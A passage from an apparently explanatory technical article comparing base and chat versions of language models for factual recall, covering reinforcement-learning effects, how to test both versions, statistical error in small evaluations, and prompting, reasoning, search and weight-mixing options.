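The trained model often gave the right answer sooner, without noticeably better reasoning. Before training, it attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to an invented Pakistani writer, and afterwards it named Rudyard Kipling at once. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so the training probably made stored facts easier to retrieve rather than adding many new ones. The sampling experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest this.

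The experiment started from the released reasoning model, not a base model, so it doesn't show whether training restored facts that post-training had hidden. The reward also scores admitting ignorance the same as a wrong answer, which probably encourages guessing. A developer who wanted honest abstentions would have to penalize false answers more heavily than admissions of ignorance. After the training, accuracy on a test of competition mathematics problems rose from 80.9% to 83.9%.

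### Choosing between the versions of an existing model

The loss varies so much between models that the best guide is a test of both versions on one's own questions. The base version needs a completion prompt with several solved examples. The chat version should get both that prompt and its own template. The tester should accept correct answers of any length and count refusals separately. If the model will work with documents, some questions should have answers found only in the documents, and others should come with documents that contradict common knowledge.

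A small test can easily mislead. If only one of the two versions is right on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 200 questions and $d = 20\%$, this is 3.2 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 6 points. With 1,000 questions and the same $d$, that gap falls to about 3 points.

A base model makes the most sense for large jobs in a fixed format, such as filling in a table of facts, especially if the chat version has lost as much recall as Gemma 3's. The user gives up conversation, reliable instruction following and most of the safety training. They also have to write the examples and cut off any output past the answer.

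Most other uses need the chat version, and its recall is often easy to improve. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's TriviaQA score by 15 points, but it also means longer waits and more computation. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already reason gained another 0.8 points on average across four models and two sets of factual questions, but slightly lowered mathematics scores for three of the four models. Search can help much more with obscure facts, as it did for Olmo 3, but the answers then depend on the quality of the pages it finds.

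A mixture of the two versions may suit someone who needs both abilities and can run their own tests. Trying a few values of $\lambda$ takes little compute, but the tests have to cover instructions and refusals as well as facts. Alternatively, the base model can supply facts and the chat model can write the replies. This avoids a compromise between the two sets of weights, but it requires running two models, and the chat model may repeat the base model's mistakes. Users of closed models can't choose the base version or mix the weights, so they have to rely on prompts, reasoning and documents.
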